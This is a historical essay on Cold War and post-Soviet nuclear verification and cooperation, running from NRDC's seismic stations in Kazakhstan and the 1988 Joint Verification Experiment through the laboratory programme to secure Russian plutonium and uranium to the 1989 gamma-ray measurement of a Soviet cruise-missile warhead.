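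A second agreement, in June 1987, relaxed the restriction. It provided for five stations more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site, which could record Soviet nuclear tests, and both sides would have access to all the data. The Soviet government was apparently more willing to let foreigners record its tests from a distance than from nearby.

The Americans had more trouble getting Soviet scientists into the United States. In September 1986 NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to help choose locations for the stations around the Nevada test site. The administration would let them visit the locations only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the American method of measuring yield with a cable lowered near the bomb, at the test site. The Soviet government refused. The seismologists got seven-day visas and came in November, but they had to choose the locations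 from slides, rock samples and maps in La Jolla, California.

A team from the University of Nevada put temporary instruments at the three sites in February 1987. The administration attached the same conditions to the next set of Soviet visas, and no Soviet scientists were there when the Americans installed permanent equipment that October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*. Nine Soviet scientists worked near the Nevada site in April 1988, according to the newspaper's *Scientists Testing Verification*. The two teams planned chemical explosions of up to 15 tons there, to match those in Kazakhstan.

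### Why each side was willing to rely on the other

The Americans took Velikhov seriously because he could get things done. Von Hippel had known him for several years without realising that he advised Gorbachev. In July 1986 Velikhov brought an international group of scientists to meet Gorbachev and had von Hippel explain test-ban verification. The meeting was on the front page of *Pravda* the next day. Someone who could arrange that could probably also get seismometers into Kazakhstan. But Velikhov's influence depended on Gorbachev's, and he could not stop the government from switching the stations off.

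NRDC's independence from Washington made it acceptable to both sides. DeWind and Cochran briefed senior State Department officials before going to Moscow, and Cochran recalls that the deputy secretary of state replied with a letter neither endorsing nor opposing the trip. The group was willing to embarrass its own government. Before the project began, Cochran had been trying to work out how many secret tests the United States had conducted. NRDC later published a study with evidence of 71 of them, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Seismic Study Finds Secret Nuclear Tests*.

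NRDC wanted a test ban and had written that goal into the agreement, so the academic seismologists' involvement mattered a great deal. The 15-member American science committee included Lynn Sykes and Paul Richards of Columbia University and other well-known specialists from American universities and companies. Endorsing bad data would have damaged their standing with colleagues. Sceptics could check their work because the project published its methods and both sides had the recordings.

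The Americans supplied and calibrated the instruments, and their scientists worked at the stations in rotating teams of two, which also gave some protection against tampering. But under the plans for the permanent stations, Soviet staff would live there continuously while Americans visited from Karkaralinsk, so the hosts would have had opportunities to tamper. The Western experts of 1958 had refused to rely on stations run by the host government for this reason. Soviet officials would have risked exposure if they had faked a record of a large earthquake, since stations around the world would have recorded the same event. A small secret explosion might have left no record elsewhere, so a treaty network would have needed stronger protection against tampering.

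The American scientists could work with the Soviets without believing that their motives were pure. One scientist told the Los Angeles Times, in *Seismology Experts*, that he strongly suspected the Soviets had more than scientific reasons for taking part, but that this did not prevent valuable experiments. He was right on both counts. The Central Committee had approved the project and ordered publicity for it on the same day, and the recordings were still useful.

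The project also led to other visits. In September 1987 Velikhov took three members of Congress and other Americans, who had just toured the stations, to a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Reagan administration said that the radar's location violated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and the Pentagon had claimed that it would direct a missile defence. The visitors agreed that the radar would violate the treaty if it came into operation, but found it badly suited to directing a missile defence. They also called it "shoddy", which annoyed Soviet scientists. One of them compared the Americans to guests who go home and tell everyone that your toilets are dirty, so your wife tells you not to invite them back. Velikhov still invited Americans back, including for a 1989 experiment on detecting a warhead aboard a Soviet ship.

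### The Reagan administration's objections

The administration's central demand was that the two governments first improve verification of the 150-kiloton limit. It wanted each side to use CORRTEX on the other's larger tests and used the visa conditions to press for this. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, publicly criticised the NRDC project.

Cochran replied that CORRTEX had nothing to do with a total ban. The method worked poorly below about 75 kilotons, and an inspector had to know where the bomb was before he could put a cable next to it. An error in the cable's placement or in the assumed properties of the surrounding rock could throw the yield estimate off by a factor of two or more, and the host could cause such an error by misleading the inspectors. The Soviet government did not want to renegotiate a signed treaty to get the United States to ratify it. To break the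 deadlock, Velikhov held a workshop in Moscow in February 1987 on measuring yields. More than two dozen scientists from eight countries took part, but the experts he invited from the American weapons laboratories did not come.

The administration had a reasonable point about the limits of what the stations could prove. Because they were switched off during Soviet tests, they could not directly verify the 150-kiloton limit. They also started operating eleven months into the moratorium, so they could not show that the Soviets had kept to it before then.

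The charge that the Soviet Union had broken the limit was much weaker. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have estimated yields above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same methods put roughly as many American tests over the limit. Random measurement error would produce results like these even if both countries complied. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, had told a Senate committee in February 1987 that the Soviet record was consistent with the limit.

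Hidden small tests were a harder problem for supporters of a ban. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a paper from Livermore, concluded that verification would need extensive networks inside the country and that even these could not guarantee identification of every explosion. The Office of Technology Assessment largely agreed, but it also showed that the answer depended on the size of the test:

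| Size of test | What monitoring could achieve, according to the Office of Technology Assessment in 1988 |
|---|---|
| Above 10 kilotons | Reliable even with stations outside the Soviet Union, because no way of hiding the test was credible |
| About 1–2 to 10 kilotons | Possible with stations throughout the country and treaty rules to limit decoupling and large chemical explosions |
| Below about 1–2 kilotons | Detection possible with an extensive internal network, but no convincing evidence that seismologists could confidently identify a decoupled test |

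Most experts thought a good network of seismometers inside the Soviet Union, backed by strict rules, could monitor a limit of about five kilotons. NRDC was therefore right that a limit much lower than 150 kilotons could be verified. Its claim about a total ban was less secure, because it depended on how much people cared about tests too small to identify.

Until September 1987, the administration's remaining objection was that a complete ban was not worth discussing while the United States relied on nuclear weapons for its security. Better instruments could not change the mind of anyone who thought the country needed to keep testing. Gregory van der Vink, who had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Christopher Paine, who had worked on test-ban legislation, later accused opponents of a ban of exaggerating the uncertainties of verification to protect testing. Both men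 knew the dispute well but were hardly neutral. Their accusation fits the administration's stated position, though some of the uncertainty about very small tests was real.

### Congress, negotiations and the Air Force

On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for all but the smallest nuclear tests for one year. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) calls this the first binding moratorium the House had adopted, and credits the project with persuading important moderates that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. Von Hippel also says the project had a "huge impact" on Congress. The provision never became law because House and Senate negotiators dropped it days before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October.

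There is good evidence that the project reached Congress. NRDC briefed members and their staff, and Edward Markey, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, held up the first seismogram in the House chamber. But Paine, who then worked with Markey, was already promoting a test ban when he attended the Moscow workshop, so the project gave an existing campaign a vivid and timely argument. The project may have changed some votes, but no one has shown that it decided the outcome.

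Later claims about the project's political influence are harder to support. On 17 September 1987, about two weeks after the chemical explosions, the two governments agreed to open step-by-step negotiations on testing, and the Reagan administration accepted a complete end to tests as the ultimate goal. Physics Today suggested that the project "may have helped". *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) goes much further, crediting the project with getting the stalled talks moving and describing it as an example of scientists achieving what politicians could not. Yet the first item in the new talks was better verification of the existing limits, which the administration had been demanding and Moscow had resisted. That looks more like a bargain between governments than a victory for NRDC. The talks led in 1988 to a Joint Verification Experiment,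 in which each side measured a nuclear test at the other's site.

Von Hippel and Cochran also link the project to the 1992 law that ended American testing. That law came six years after the project began, and the Soviet Union had collapsed by then. The stations may have helped keep Congress interested in a ban, but their effect would be very hard to separate from that of other events.

The project's influence on the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 report is easier to document. The report described the stations, printed their data and took the possible benefits of high frequencies seriously. Three of the four seismologists who chaired the report's technical workshops sat on the project's science committee, as did four members of the report's advisory panel, and Archambeau attended all four workshops. But the panel also included staff from the weapons laboratories and a former director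 of the CIA, so the project's supporters could not simply dictate the conclusions. The report did not endorse Archambeau's most optimistic conclusions, which suggests that his supporters did not control the outcome.

NRDC had said early on that it was willing to hand the project over to the US government. Cochran's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) records that the Air Force took over the seismic programme and its funding in 1988. Cochran recalls that Paine, by then working for Senator Edward Kennedy, drafted legislation that quietly arranged the transfer. If he is right, Congress made the decision, so the transfer is not good evidence that the administration had changed its mind about the project. Berger's team continued for another year or two on Air Force money, without NRDC.

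## American and Russian weapons laboratories, 1988–2014

The American seismologists who went to Kazakhstan in 1986 came from universities and worked for a private group. In January 1988 the American government sent its own delegation, including scientists from its weapons laboratories, to the Semipalatinsk test site to prepare the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country would measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

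The contacts they made led to more than two decades of cooperation. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the weapons laboratories did physics experiments together and then worked on protecting Russian plutonium and uranium from theft. Los Alamos staff gave their account in *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round table in the laboratory's magazine, *Los Alamos Science*. Hecker, who had become the laboratory's director in 1986, later edited *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a two-volume book with accounts by more than 100 American and Russian participants. These participants had good reason to think well of their own work. Congressional auditors, who had less at stake, counted the money and the buildings.

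### Measuring two explosions

The Soviets still wanted to measure yields from seismic waves, and the Americans with CORRTEX, their cable method. Donald Eilers, a Los Alamos scientist who had worked on CORRTEX since 1975, recalled that for a year and a half the delegations in Geneva basically looked at one another across the table. In September 1987 the two foreign ministers ended the deadlock by proposing that both sides try their methods on real explosions, an idea each side later claimed as its own.

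CORRTEX measures an explosion's yield by tracking its shock wave through the surrounding rock. Inspectors lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and an instrument at the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their reflections to measure how much of it is left. The rate at which the cable shortens shows how fast the shock wave is moving. A larger explosion pushes the wave farther before it slows to a given speed. In uniform rock this distance grows with the cube root of the yield, so an explosion eight times as large produces the same speed twice as far away.

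The estimated yield therefore depends on the cube of the distance, so a small error in the cable's position causes a large error in the yield. If the cable is 10 metres from the bomb but the inspectors believe it is 9, they will underestimate the yield by 27 per cent (0.9³ = 0.73). A 200-kiloton test would look like 146 kilotons and appear legal.

Because the type of rock matters too, the scientists took samples from the site of each explosion, measured how shock waves moved through them, and used the measurements in a computer model. John Shaner of Los Alamos and Vadim Simonenko, from one of the two main Soviet weapons laboratories, worried that their models would give different results. When they compared their first rock measurements in Nevada in July 1988, the results were so close that both men were relieved. The two sides had agreed on a procedure beforehand, whereas at Geneva in 1959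 the delegations already had the data when they argued over which measurements to count.

A cable measurement at Semipalatinsk could also make distant seismic estimates more accurate. Seismologists use formulas of the form M = a + b log Y, where M is magnitude and Y is yield, and the dispute over Soviet compliance was largely about the right value of a for Kazakhstan. If seismologists already knew b, they could calculate a using Y from the cable measurement of one explosion and M from their distant stations. Strictly, this would calibrate only the part of the test site where the bomb went off.

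The two teams measured an American explosion, Kearsarge, in Nevada in August 1988 and a Soviet one, Shagan, at Semipalatinsk in September. According to Eilers, their results agreed well both times. Hecker said in an interview with Phippen (2020) that Los Alamos had picked a device very close to 150 kilotons, but Eilers recalled wanting the yields well below the limit so that nobody could complain of a violation. Hecker also feared that the bomb would fail to go off in front of the Soviets, which would have damaged faith in the whole American arsenal.

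### From the experiment to the treaty

The verification rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took nearly two more years to finish. The governments had to settle how far in advance to announce a test and whether to allow foreigners at the site. The scientists worked on devices to stop the measuring cables from picking up secrets about the bomb. They faced a similar problem later when they tried to measure warheads. The treaty took effect in late 1990, sixteen years after President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it. Soviet or Russian inspectors later applied the new rules to tests in Nevada, including one of the last American underground tests, in 1992.

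The experiment helped make ratification possible by showing that the close-range measurements the Reagan administration had demanded would work. Arms Control Wonk's *Doomed to Cooperate with the Nuclear Competition* (2018) also credits it with correcting mistaken assumptions about Soviet cheating. But Livermore had already judged in 1987 that the Soviet record was consistent with the limit. The joint measurements probably mattered most to officials who did not trust seismology.

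The experiment also changed how the scientists saw each other, though they were not friendly at first. Soviet guards at Semipalatinsk stopped the Americans about fifty yards short of the agreed boundary for their walks, and an American ambassador and a Soviet general had to settle the dispute. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, broke the agreed rules by shipping to Nevada two oscilloscopes that could record secret details of the American bomb. Eilers thought he did it to show off Soviet technology. Mikhailov had once sat on a committee that chose American cities as nuclear targets. He told Eilers that it made a big difference now that he could put faces to those cities.

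Over a meal in Nevada, one of the Soviet scientists told Hecker that the two sides should do joint science experiments instead of joint verification experiments.

### How the laboratories came to meet

Some of the American and Soviet scientists had followed each other's work for decades. Max Fowler of Los Alamos and Alexander Pavlovskii, from a secret Soviet weapons laboratory, both used explosives to create extremely strong magnetic fields. In their generators, an explosion strengthens a magnetic field by squeezing the metal tube it is trapped in. Halving the tube's radius makes the field about four times as strong. Fowler first came across Pavlovskii's name in 1965, but they did not meet until 1982.

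Around that time, the US Air Force was so impressed by the reported performance of one of Pavlovskii's generators that it asked Los Alamos to build a copy, which cost almost $300,000. Pavlovskii was in the audience when the Americans presented the results in 1983, and he asked such awkward questions that Fowler admitted they had copied his generator to see whether it worked as well as he claimed. It worked better than he claimed in one respect and less well in another. Los Alamos therefore had good evidence about his competence, and some about his honesty, long before it could work with him.

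The Soviet scientists were the first to propose working together. In 1989 Pavlovskii wrote to Fowler suggesting a joint programme, but Fowler had no way to respond. In August 1990 Shaner and three Livermore scientists visited the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, then a secret city called Chelyabinsk-70, where their hosts gave them a list of thirteen possible topics. That October Mikhailov took Eilers and other Americans to the laboratory at Sarov, then called Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed their first atomic bomb.

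Washington was slower. The National Security Council demanded a plan for future visits, and Shaner wrote one in December 1990. The council was busy with the Gulf War, and Los Alamos heard nothing for about nine months. Hecker got his chance to visit in December 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and American officials worried that its weapons scientists might go to work for Iraq or Iran. The energy secretary, James Watkins, asked his laboratory directors how to keep the scientists at home. Hecker suggested asking the directors of the Russian laboratories, and Watkins told him to go.

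The directors of the Sarov and Snezhinsk laboratories visited the United States in February 1992, and Hecker and the director of Livermore went to Russia later that month. In an office in Snezhinsk they drew up a list of joint projects that ranged from physics to the control of nuclear material. Watkins approved the physics projects almost at once, but projects involving nuclear material had to go through the same slow approval process as government aid to Russia. The laboratories started with physics partly because it was the only work they could get permission for.

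### Physics for $200,000

The Russians were already tired of American visitors. In June 1992 Vladimir Belugin, the director at Sarov, told a Los Alamos team that Americans "talk, talk, talk but never do anything". He said this would be their last visit unless it produced something, and walked out.

By the end of the week the scientists had agreed on two sets of experiments. Los Alamos signed contracts that October to pay $100,000 for a test of a very large generator at Sarov and another $100,000 for five of Pavlovskii's smaller ones. The Department of Energy provided no extra money, so Hecker used the laboratory's own research budget. Shaner and his colleague Steve Younger arranged to pay only when the Russians delivered the work, so that critics could not say the money had gone to something else.

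Pavlovskii died in February 1993, before either set of experiments. Younger was very worried, because Pavlovskii's friendship with Fowler had done so much to start the cooperation. At a banquet in Sarov a few weeks later, Younger sat next to Yuri Trutnev, a senior weapons designer who suspected that the Americans would buy Russian technology and leave. They talked so intensely that neither ate, and by the end Trutnev had agreed to proceed step by step. The personal trust had not passed automatically to Pavlovskii's colleagues, but it could be rebuilt with them.

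Security stayed tight despite the trust between the scientists. When the Americans inspected the large generator in August 1993, a ring of Russian technicians stood around them and bumped into anyone who strayed. The two teams fired it successfully the next month. That October, eight Russians came to Los Alamos and helped measure how strong a magnetic field a high-temperature superconductor can withstand before it stops superconducting. These were the first joint experiments inside the laboratory's fence.

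Los Alamos had now paid what it promised, and the Russian equipment had worked. The experiments also gave both sides practice in writing contracts and arranging visits, in a field where failure would have embarrassed them but put no nuclear material at risk.

### Plutonium in a lunchbox

The Soviet Union had kept its nuclear material safe mainly by watching people. It locked the weapons laboratories inside closed cities, had the security services monitor the staff, and punished violations severely. Facilities often required two employees and a security officer to be present when anyone handled the material. They kept their accounts on paper, mainly to track production. Ronald Augustson, a Los Alamos expert on protecting nuclear material, learned that plants sometimes set aside extra plutonium in case they needed it later, and then lost track of it.

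By the early 1990s the staff were going unpaid and the state was much weaker, so theft by employees became a serious danger. But Russian officials found this very hard to discuss. On his first visit in February 1992, Hecker asked how the Russians would find out within a couple of hours whether all their plutonium was there. Nobody answered. More than two years later, Hecker asked Belugin how he knew that nobody was leaving Sarov with plutonium in a lunchbox. Belugin said that it could not happen, because the consequences would be grave. When Hecker kept pressing, Belugin finally said, "It's a problem."

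The American government was already offering help through the Nunn–Lugar programme, which Congress had created in 1991 to use Pentagon money to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. Augustson and his colleague Mark Mullen worked on the programme's plans for a large Russian storage site, but little happened because the governments argued about money and procedure. Mullen used the delay to get to know his Russian counterparts. In October 1992 he sketched a computerised accounting system on a paper napkin for Sergei Zykov, a scientist from Sarov, who understood it at once.

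In April 1994 Hecker met Charles Curtis, who had just taken charge of national security programmes at the Department of Energy. At a hearing the day before, a congressional committee had criticised Curtis over reported thefts of Russian nuclear material. Thomas Cochran, who had organised the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, was among those who prompted the hearing. Hecker proposed that the laboratories tackle the problem directly, and Curtis found $2 million. Younger then telephoned Radi Il'kaev, a senior scientist at Sarov, who got approval from Moscow over a weekend. Hecker and Belugin signed the first contracts in June, and by January 1995 the laboratories had a working demonstration at Sarov, with half of its equipment from each country.

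### Protecting one reactor in Moscow

The Kurchatov Institute, a civilian research centre in Moscow, held several tons of material that could be used in bombs. When the Los Alamos team visited in June 1994, they found highly enriched uranium in a reactor whose guard did not have a rifle, and some of the institute's windows had no bars.

*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, describes the laboratories' work at one reactor that held about 80 kilograms of such material. The laboratories installed a new fence, sensors, better lighting and television cameras, so that guards could detect an intruder and see who it was. At the entrance they added a portal monitor, a doorway fitted with detectors that respond to radiation from nuclear material, and a metal detector, which can help reveal a metal container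 used to block that radiation. The uranium storage rooms had their own alarms and locks. A computer kept track of the material, so staff no longer had to search paper records to find out what was missing.

The Department of Energy and the Pentagon funded the work. American laboratories signed contracts directly with the Russian institute and could buy equipment in either country. The programme's rules required American laboratory staff to check each piece of work against the contract before they paid for it, much as Younger and Shaner had done with the physics experiments. They could visit the site or, if it was more secret, look at photographs, videotapes and records. GAO auditors saw the new equipment at the reactor in March 1995.

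The auditors visited another building at the institute. It held several hundred kilograms of bomb material but had no fence of its own and only one unarmed guard. Nobody asked the auditors for identification, though an institute official was with them. Material at the institute could still be easy to steal even after a successful upgrade to one building.

Augustson and Mullen gained access to the Kurchatov Institute through friends there from their earlier work with the IAEA, rather than through joint physics experiments. The site was also much less secret than a weapons laboratory. Doing physics first mattered more at Sarov, where two years of joint physics came before any agreement on securing plutonium. Discussions between Mullen and Zykov about accounting systems, which began in 1992, also helped prepare for that agreement.

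### Comparing the two programmes

By the time of GAO's first audit, the laboratories had spent most of their money while the official programme had barely started spending:

| | Official government programme, 1991–95 | Laboratory programme, 1994–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to projects | $59.2 million | $17.1 million |
| Spent | $3.8 million | $14.3 million |
| Share of committed money spent | 6% | 84% |
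| Progress | No project complete by January 1996; first equipment in place at a Russian site with bomb material | Better controls at two research reactors; radiation monitors at five facilities |

The spending figures exaggerate the difference. GAO had earlier found that work done under the Pentagon's wider programme was worth almost twice its recorded spending. Even if the same was true here, the official programme had used only about 13 per cent of its committed money. The official programme was also working in four countries and helping them write national regulations. After Pentagon officials objected to how a draft of the audit portrayed the two programmes' relative success, GAO changed it to stress that the programmes complemented each other.

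The official programme had to buy American goods and services where possible and had formal rights to audit how Russia used them. Pentagon officials said that both conditions slowed it down. The Russian atomic energy ministry also caused much of the delay by refusing, until January 1995, to let the official programme into any plant that handled bomb material. A more cautious approach could have given the governments stronger rights to see where the money went, but the laboratories gave up some of this protection to start sooner.

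Costs are harder to compare because neither programme had finished many sites. Officials estimated that each facility would cost $5 million to $10 million, which put the whole programme at between $400 million for 80 facilities and $1.35 billion for 135.

### Where the access stopped

The government merged the management of the two programmes under the Department of Energy in fiscal year 1996. Four years later, the department had spent $481 million. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a second audit, it had finished work in 113 of the 332 buildings that needed it. These buildings held about 50 of the 650 tons of material at risk, or 7 per cent. The weapons complex had over 90 per cent of the material but the least finished work:

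| Type of site | Buildings needing work | Buildings finished by February 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian civilian sites | 104 | 59 |
| Russian weapons complex | 171 | 11 |
| Russian naval sites | 29 | 15 |
| Other former Soviet states | 28 | 28 |

Russian law treated information about the buildings and materials in the weapons complex as a state secret. At Sarov, the American team could not tell which buildings had received the security systems it paid for. In September 1999 the Department of Energy suspended new work at Sarov, Snezhinsk and four plants that assembled and dismantled weapons, because its people could not get in. The scientists' longest friendships were at Sarov and Snezhinsk. Those friendships had got the Americans into offices, test areas and a demonstration room, but they did not persuade the ministry to open the buildings that mattered most.

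Russian security managers had understandable reasons for this. Bunn (2016), a scholar who had helped shape the American programmes, points out in *Doomed to Cooperate*, a review of Hecker's book, that the Soviet nuclear security system existed mainly to keep American spies out. Now its managers had to accept Americans inside their most sensitive sites as part of the solution. Younger recalled similar fears among opponents in the United States, who thought the scientists might be giving away secrets or might be spies themselves.

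Work in the weapons complex was also slow for more ordinary reasons. Americans could not enter, so Russian staff had to install the equipment, and at one site they did it only in their spare time. A Russian contractor took 22 months to produce an incomplete design for one building.

The Russian navy was more open. Its leaders took the danger seriously after several incidents, including the theft of 4.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium by two sailors in 1993. The American side limited its team to four people and promised to keep the work secret, even from colleagues at the laboratories. Cooperation eventually extended to nuclear warhead storage sites, according to *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (Roth, 2016). Personal relationships helped, but in this case the navy's leaders also wanted the work done.

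### Was it really trust?

Hecker argues in *Doomed to Cooperate* that early scientific projects built professional respect, which made trust easier to establish. The best evidence comes from 1994. In March, American officials proposed starting work at two Russian plants that made highly enriched uranium fuel. The atomic energy ministry refused, saying the subject was too sensitive. Three months later, the same ministry let Los Alamos sign contracts for security work at Sarov, which was far more secret.

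But the laboratories also offered the ministry a different deal from the official programme's. They could pay Russian scientists and buy Russian equipment without the formal audit rights that came with the official programme. They began at Sarov with a demonstration that did not itself protect any bomb material. Russian officials might have preferred this offer even from strangers. In January 1995 the ministry also agreed to let the official programme into five sensitive facilities, so the laboratories' head start was only about seven months. Their example may well have helped change the ministry's mind.

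The Russians' need for money was certainly important. By 1992 scientists at Sarov had gone without several pay cheques, and some could not afford medicine for their children. In August 1993 Belugin told Younger that if America was not going to help, "we are going to have to do something else." But Pavlovskii had proposed cooperation in 1989, before the worst of the crisis, and he insisted in 1992 that the Russians did not want welfare.

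Belugin and Trutnev also had little interest at first in an international fund for former weapons scientists, because they did not want to share sensitive work with so many countries. They preferred Los Alamos, their old rival, to a more neutral partner, which suggests that respect affected their choice, though the fund also had little money to give out until 1994. Once it did, scientists from the two Russian laboratories received a quarter to a third of its funding. The Russians also hoped that working with Los Alamos would impress their own government and help them get money from it.

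Fear best explains the timing on the American side. Hecker had been seeking approval for joint work for at least a year before Watkins became worried about Russian scientists going abroad. He wrote to the next energy secretary about the danger of theft and got little response until Congress embarrassed Curtis more than a year later. Each time, Hecker already had a proposal and willing Russian colleagues, so the laboratories could act quickly, but they could not create the political demand themselves.

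Russian scientists also needed permission. Joseph Pilat, a policy specialist at Los Alamos, warned his colleagues in the 1996 round table against thinking that Soviet scientists had been free to do as they liked. He remembered Soviet experts who all expressed the same opinions but began every statement by saying that it was only their personal view. Mikhailov had to speak twice with Gorbachev's deputy to arrange the 1990 visit to Sarov. As Russia's first minister of atomic energy, he then gave his scientists political protection, which Bunn considers crucial.

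Trust and permission are hard to separate here, because Mikhailov had led the Soviet team in Nevada. It was partly luck that the Joint Verification Experiment had introduced American weapons scientists to someone who would soon be able to approve their projects. Trust seems to have helped the laboratories use opportunities that money, fear and political permission had created. It made cooperation faster and probably made the Russians more willing to admit problems, but it was never enough on its own.

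### Did the laboratories prevent a disaster?

In the book's epilogue, Hecker says that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came true. There was no serious accident, hardly any nuclear material disappeared, and nobody stole a nuclear weapon. Elsewhere in the book, he says that the professionalism and patriotism of Russian nuclear workers, together with American help, "saved the world from potential disaster". He also told Phippen that Russian scientists stayed in the country despite horrible economic conditions because they were incredibly patriotic.

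American security equipment cannot be the main reason no disaster happened in the 1990s. In early 2000, buildings with finished systems still held only 7 per cent of the material. Partly finished systems may have protected some of the rest, but for most of the decade Russia relied mainly on its own fences, guards and people. Hecker himself said in 1996 that the danger of scientists leaving for Iraq or Iran had always seemed quite small to him, and Pilat thought people had exaggerated the danger of theft as well. If they were right, there may have been fewer disasters to prevent than American officials feared.

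In 1992 an employee of a research institute near Moscow stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium on 20 to 25 separate occasions. Police later arrested men trying to sell about 3 kilograms in St Petersburg and seized another 2.7 kilograms in Prague. Even with the sailors' 4.5 kilograms, the total is less than half of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. But GAO noted that the authorities had detected the known smuggling by chance. Many facilities did not have complete inventories, so nobody could know how much had disappeared unnoticed.

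The laboratories can make a stronger case for particular sites. Uranium would have been much harder to steal from the Kurchatov reactor after 1995 than before. The programme may also have kept some scientists in their jobs and encouraged Russian managers to take theft by employees seriously, but these effects are difficult to measure. The programme almost certainly reduced the risk of a disaster, though there is no good way to show that one would have happened without it.

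### How the cooperation ended

Cooperation had been declining for years before 2014. The two governments wanted different things from it. In December 2010, GAO suggested that Congress consider giving the Department of Energy more time to finish its security work in Russia, according to a National Academies summary.

After the crisis in Ukraine began in February 2014, both governments stopped approving meetings between their weapons scientists, who could no longer even attend each other's conferences. Washington would still work on nuclear security but not on science or nuclear energy, the areas Moscow wanted to pursue, while Moscow no longer wanted American help with its own security. Hecker complained that each government treated what the other wanted as a favour. In the 1990s the laboratories could offer both kinds of work together, so each side got something it valued, but the two sides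 had little left to trade once their governments separated the work.

The scientists still trusted each other. Il'kaev and Evgeny Avrorin, the former directors at Sarov and Snezhinsk, had planned to edit *Doomed to Cooperate* with Hecker, but in 2015 his Russian colleagues told him that political circumstances no longer allowed them to publish a joint book. They let him use the Russian articles, which had already passed a secrecy review. In 1996 Shaner had been confident that even a more conservative Russian government would see the value of the laboratories' joint work. He was right for almost two decades, until the two governments stopped it.

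In 2016 Russia also suspended an agreement on disposing of plutonium and another on nuclear energy research. Roth judged that the suspensions made little practical difference, because hardly any joint work remained under the agreements. Michael Krepon, a veteran arms control analyst, suggested in Arms Control Wonk in 2018 that a new joint verification experiment might help restore contact. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, so such an experiment would now have no agreed limits to support. Whether the weapons laboratories still have any direct contact is unconfirmed.

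## Measuring warheads without revealing their design, 1989–2002

American and Russian weapons scientists came to trust each other through years of joint experiments, but neither side could show the other the inside of a warhead. An inspector checking that a country is giving up a warhead has to know that the object in front of him is one. He could find out by taking it apart or measuring it thoroughly, but then he would also learn how it was built.

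Scientists have no right to share the secret, even with foreign colleagues who are friends. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. Shea (2001), who ran the IAEA's work on this problem, explained in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that neither the United States nor Russia could declare the secret properties of its weapons material to the agency without breaking that treaty and its own laws.

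The two governments had avoided the problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 by agreeing to destroy the missiles but not the warheads. According to von Hippel and colleagues, a Reagan administration official explained at the ratification hearings that verifying the destruction of warheads would be too intrusive.

### A warhead on a Soviet cruiser

The next dispute was about cruise missiles at sea. A nuclear cruise missile often looks identical to a conventional one and fits on almost any ship. The Soviet government wanted to limit the nuclear ones, but the American government, which was ahead in deploying them, said that nobody could verify a limit. The US Navy did not want Soviet inspectors on its ships, and it refused to confirm or deny that any ship carried nuclear weapons, a sensitive matter in many foreign ports. The American government reluctantly agreed to joint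 experiments at a summit in December 1987, but Cochran (1989) complained that it had done nothing since and had opposed the experiment he organised.

Cochran and Velikhov, who had set up the seismic stations in Kazakhstan together, decided in 1988 to test whether radiation detectors could find a nuclear warhead on a ship. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Cochran (2011) recalls telling Velikhov that he was about to spend $70,000 on detectors and needed a promise that he could use them on a real warhead, which Velikhov gave. Yuli Khariton, the head of the weapons laboratory at Sarov, objected strongly and later told von Hippel that Gorbachev had overruled him.

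On 5 July 1989 the Soviet cruiser *Slava* was anchored off Yalta with one nuclear-armed missile in a launch tube above the deck. Five American physicists, acting as private citizens, had brought a germanium detector. They had only their hosts' word that the ship carried no other nuclear weapons. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at its own energies, and a cooled germanium crystal measures those energies precisely enough to tell isotopes apart. Fetter and von Hippel wrote in *The Black Sea Experiment* (1990) that neither government had ever knowingly let outsiders bring such an instrument so close to one of its warheads.

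The hosts allowed ten minutes of measurement, and a KGB officer stood over the Americans to enforce the limit. Cochran and Steve Fetter, a physicist at the University of Maryland, got around it by adding set-up and calibration runs before the official one, and collected about 24 minutes of data. (In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Steve Fetter* (2026), Fetter remembers the limit as five minutes.) The extra runs improved their data but also gave hosts a good reason to want limits built into the instrument instead of relying on visitors' promises.

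Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, reported these count rates:

| Position of the detector | Distance from the warhead | Gamma rays counted per second |
|---|---|---|
| On the launch tube, above the warhead | 0.73 metres | 393 |
| On the empty tube next to it | 2.9 metres | 36 |
| On the deck | 27 metres | 11.2 |
| Farther along the deck | 32 metres | 11.1 |

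On the deck, the detector picked up almost nothing but natural background radiation. The signal from a warhead falls with the square of the distance, and the background above the ship varied by about a factor of two. A higher total count would therefore have revealed the warhead only within 2 to 5 metres. Gamma rays at the energies of particular isotopes were more convincing evidence. The team found both uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and estimated that it could have identified them through the launch tube from about 4 metres.

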